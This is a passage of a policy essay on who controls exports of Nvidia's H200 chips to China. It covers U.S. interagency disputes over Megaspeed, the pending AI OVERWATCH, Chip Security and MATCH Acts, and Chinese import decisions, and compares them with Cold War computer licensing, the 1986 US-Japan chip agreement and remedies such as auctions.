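Nvidia also made a choice. If the estimate is right, it shipped hundreds of thousands of chips before it knew whether Beijing would allow them in. The stockpile therefore probably resulted from American licenses, Chinese delay and Nvidia's commercial gamble. Each government used a veto, and the result may not have been what either wanted.

Both governments may still be fairly content with this outcome, since the U.S. Treasury collects the duty whether or not anyone uses the chips, and Chinese chipmakers keep their customers. But that isn't evidence of a plan. An instruction from Beijing to hold the chips as a reserve would be, and no such instruction is public.

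### Who decides in Washington?

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China, shows how much U.S. officials can disagree with one another. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on November 5, 2026, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled it each time, according to six unnamed sources cited in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). The article reports that at the November meeting, the secretaries of the Treasury, State and Defense all favored the controls, while Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China.

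The Commerce Department denied that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Lutnick that day. Bessent then made the main complaint himself on television on November 13. He said the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the U.S. Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months but that Commerce was in charge, according to the Associated Press story *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). "Commerce has the pen," he said, according to *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026).

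Formally, a committee of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy makes these decisions, with Commerce leading and the Treasury consulted when appropriate. In practice, Commerce could block an addition by doing nothing, and by November it had not added a company to the list in more than a year, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security*. They also cite a New York Times report that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, abruptly stopped an investigation into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. If that is right, Nvidia influenced enforcement as well as policy.

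When the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on rented computing in mid-November, it announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president. Agencies often draft rules together, but an agency rarely says that others wrote a rule it issued. The Treasury usually has only a consulting role in this field, so the statement suggests that the White House had taken control of the matter from Commerce. Commerce may also have been telling the industry whom to blame.

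The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed probably hastened the rule but did not prompt it, since The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had described the project earlier. Lutnick's warning has not come true so far. China complained about the rule, but it extended one of its suspensions of mineral controls a day after Commerce listed Megaspeed. The larger test of his warning is the January 10 deadline for the rare earth rules.

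### What Congress wants to take back

Congress used its own powers to publish the license data and question Huang, and it is now trying to change who makes the decisions. On December 9, 2026, The Business Times reported that the House's final version of the annual defense bill contained three export control measures: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Neither chamber had passed that version, and Trump would still have to sign it.

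AI OVERWATCH would affect the H200 most. Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a full text in June, which negotiators may since have changed. These are its main categories for sales to Chinese companies:

| Kind of chip | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 21,000 or more | Nvidia B200 | Automatic denial |
| First marketed after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Any future export version | Automatic denial |
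| Older chip with a TPP of 4,800 to 21,000, or memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more | H200, H20 | License, after 30 days' notice to Congress |
| Not designed or marketed for data centers | RTX Pro 5500 | Outside the bill |

The text would also cancel every existing license for the covered chips. Commerce would then have to reject all new applications until two weeks after it gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration opposed to sales could prolong the ban by delaying it. The effect on H200s already in Hong Kong is uncertain. They have left the United States, but if Nvidia still owns them, it might need a valid license to transfer them to a customer.

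Under the June text, officials would have to certify before approving a sale that the government has no information that the buyer supports China's military, intelligence or surveillance work, even indirectly. They would find this very hard to certify for Tencent or Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Officials could therefore still license H200s, but almost never to the largest buyers.

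The White House objected to the AI Overwatch Act in January, when David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, endorsed a post that said the bill "handicaps Trump's ability" to position the country against China, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it anyway, by 42 votes to 2. The administration may have been divided on this too, since Mast said his text drew partly on its technical assistance. The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) compares the bill to Congress's review of foreign arms sales, which dates from 1976.

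The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to set security mechanisms for chips after they are exported, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The Senate's version would require location tracking and make exporters report diversion or tampering. Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI argued in September that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" would put off foreign buyers, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Tracking would give Washington more control over where chips are, but it would reveal much less about how they are used, because a chip that stays in its approved location in Johor can still serve a customer in Shanghai.

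The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to restrict chipmaking equipment, so it would mainly limit China's own chip production. Beijing denounced all three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reports that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking chairman, first backed the bills on December 3, the day of Huang's hearing. The defense bill included three such measures, a year after Nvidia had kept one out. Nvidia's influence over American policy depends on its standing with a few officials, which it can lose within weeks.

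### Who decides in Beijing?

China's instructions have changed or conflicted, as with January's customs block and the approvals that soon followed, but no official in Beijing has gone on television to blame another ministry.

Agencies with different jobs could produce this pattern, because one that promotes domestic chips has less reason to admit the H200 than one concerned with growth. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found in *Policy Making in China* (1988) that large energy projects resulted from long bargaining among ministries and provinces, even when top leaders had stated their wishes. But a united leadership could have produced the same reversals by changing its mind, or by tightening and loosening import limits as talks with Washington went on. The public evidence doesn't distinguish these explanations.

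Provincial governments have their own interests. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used domestic chips, after companies complained that these chips used more power. A subsidy leaves the choice of chip to the company, so this part of Chinese policy works through the market. State institutions can also want chips that national policy discourages, like the public university that advertised its purchase of two H200s.

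Americans know about the quarrel over Megaspeed because officials leaked it, Congress could call witnesses and Bessent wanted it known. Chinese officials have fewer reasons to talk and more to fear if they do, so their silence doesn't show that they agree.

### Cold War computer licenses

Western governments licensed computer exports for political reasons long before Nvidia existed. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on exports to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, including computers above certain performance levels. A member that wanted to sell a listed item could ask for an exception, and any other member could veto the request.

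The Soviet state also controlled computer imports. There were no private importers, and a state trading organization bought foreign computers for institutes and ministries. A British computer sent to Moscow needed more approvals than an H200 does. It required a British license, CoCom's consent and a Soviet decision to buy it, as well as a U.S. license if it contained enough American parts.

The British company ICL needed American agreement to sell two large computers to a physics institute at Serpukhov, south of Moscow. The United States resisted because it feared military use, then agreed in 1971 on condition that Westerners could monitor the machines. In 1977 Washington refused to let the American company Control Data sell a Cyber 76 for Soviet weather forecasting. In 1978 President Carter used security licensing to protest about human rights, blocking the sale of a Sperry Univac computer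 to the news agency TASS after Soviet courts had convicted prominent dissidents.

Computers were also smuggled past export controls during the Cold War. In 1983, Swedish and West German customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer system that had passed through South Africa on its way to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union and its allies also copied the design of IBM's System/360, much as China now builds substitutes for Nvidia's chips. U.S. agencies were no more united than they are today. In the 1980s the Defense Department fought the Commerce Department for a larger role in licensing, and in 1985 President Reagan gave Defense a say over some exports to non-communist countries.

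Computer licensing under CoCom was closer to full state control than H200 licensing is, because the Soviet state both bought the computers and controlled their import. ByteDance is a private company that wants more chips than its government will allow in, and it looks for ways around the limit, such as renting computing power in Malaysia, an option Soviet institutes did not have. CoCom was also a group of governments, whereas the United States now acts mostly alone and relies on its jurisdiction over American technology to restrict foreign sellers.

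### The 1986 semiconductor agreement

The closest precedent for two governments managing trade in chips is the agreement the United States and Japan signed in September 1986. Japanese companies had taken most of the world market for DRAM, the standard memory chip, and American rivals accused them of selling below cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American companies' trade group, had filed a trade complaint in 1985. Douglas Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996) shows how strongly the American industry shaped the U.S. government's demands.

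The agreement regulated chip prices more than either government does today. The Commerce Department used each Japanese company's costs to calculate a "fair market value" for certain memory chips, and the company could not sell them in the United States for less. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, agreed to monitor prices in other countries. A secret side letter recorded an expectation that foreign companies would win more than 20% of Japan's chip market within five years.

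MITI had few legal powers to enforce this, so it issued forecasts and urged companies to produce less. Washington wasn't satisfied, and in April 1987 Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods. By 1988 memory chips were scarce and expensive, though the agreement was only partly responsible because computer sales were also booming. Much of the gain went to the Japanese producers whose pricing had prompted the complaint and to new competitors such as Samsung, while American computer makers paid more. The foreign share of Japan's market did pass 20%, at the end of 1992.

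MITI's guidance gave Japanese chipmakers more pricing power by helping competitors restrain output together. China's limits on the H200 could also give Huawei and Cambricon more pricing power once they can make enough chips to supply the market. But the United States and China have no agreement on the H200 like the written one between the United States and Japan in 1986, which set a shared target that Washington could punish Tokyo for missing.

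The case is also relevant to Beijing's unwritten rules. The European Community challenged the arrangement under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the predecessor of the World Trade Organization. Japan argued that MITI's guidance was not binding. In 1988 a panel ruled against Japan because the guidance and the monitoring behind it restricted exports even without a legal order. A country that challenged China's informal import limits could cite that decision, though it would still have to prove what officials had said.

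### Power over chokepoints

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman give a general account of this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. It can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples are the internet and the SWIFT system for bank messages.

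Nearly all the most advanced chips depend on American designs or tools, so Washington can deny Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China even when a Taiwanese factory makes them. It also gets lists of buyers and remote users from license applications. China can likewise restrict the supply of rare earths because it controls their refining, and it collects similar information through end-user certificates.

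The theory fits the H200 less well, because China, the target, turned down the chips the United States was offering. Farrell and Newman did expect targets to try to protect themselves, and Beijing's refusal makes sense as protection against another sudden ban. Such responses also mean that a chokepoint can lose value each time a government uses it.

Critics have pointed to this weakness. Daniel Drezner, introducing *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (2021), asked how often such coercion works and how long the networks survive it. The H200 case justifies the question, since American control over Nvidia's exports has not stopped China from building a rival. Lars Gjesvik, in *Private Infrastructure in Weaponized Interdependence* (2023), argues that the companies that own a network's infrastructure shape what states can do with it. BIS, for instance, relies on Nvidia's own certification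 that exports won't take factory capacity from American buyers.

Farrell and Newman noted that a state needs suitable domestic institutions to exploit a hub. For example, Washington had the authority to restrict Megaspeed's chip purchases, but for about a year officials could not agree to do so.

### Would published rules, votes or auctions reduce discretion?

Publishing the criteria is the mildest remedy. BIS already publishes technical ceilings, but it could also publish the maximum for each buyer and its reasons for refusals. Beijing could define when an H200 purchase is "necessary." Companies could then plan, and outsiders could see whether officials treated similar buyers alike.

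A drawback of public limits is that companies design products to fit them, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800. AI OVERWATCH addresses this by excluding data center chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, from the list of permitted chips. That prevents new designs for China, but as the permitted chips age, the law will gradually become a ban. The June text would let BIS revise the bill's thresholds two years after the strategy reached Congress, if a majority of an interagency committee approved. The Business Times reported a period of at least 18 months in the December version, so negotiators may have shortened it.

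Legislative review would reduce the president's freedom less than its supporters suggest. Under the June text, Congress could stop a license only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Arms sales work the same way, and Congress has never blocked one with such a resolution. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The main benefits of review would be to delay sales and to show lawmakers the buyer and the quantity before a sale instead of months afterwards.

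Congress has also tried reviewing computer exports before, but the process couldn't keep up with improvements in computers. A 1997 law made the president give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the performance level at which certain computer exports to countries such as China needed review. In 1999, Apple advertised its new Power Mac as a machine that the government classified as a supercomputer, while a higher limit that President Clinton had already announced had not yet taken effect. Congress cut the notice period to 60 days the next year. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, had a similar worry about AI OVERWATCH. "Congress is not a good regulator," he told the committee, and he suggested moving congressional review to the start of the application process so that it wouldn't hold up production.

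Auctions would leave officials the least discretion over who gets the chips. If Beijing auctioned permits for 200,000 H200s and companies valued each chip at $54,000, twice its official price, they would bid up to $27,000 per chip, and the government could collect as much as $5.4 billion. New Zealand and Australia auctioned some import quotas in the 1980s. The United States would find it harder to hold such auctions, because the Constitution bars export taxes and federal law forbids fees for license applications.

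The richest companies would probably win most of the permits at auction, which is roughly what happens already. A government could reserve a share for universities and small developers, or cap what any one bidder may buy, but each exception would bring back some of the discretion the auction was meant to remove. Officials would still choose how many permits to sell, and the two governments' limits on the H200 have differed by hundreds of thousands of chips.
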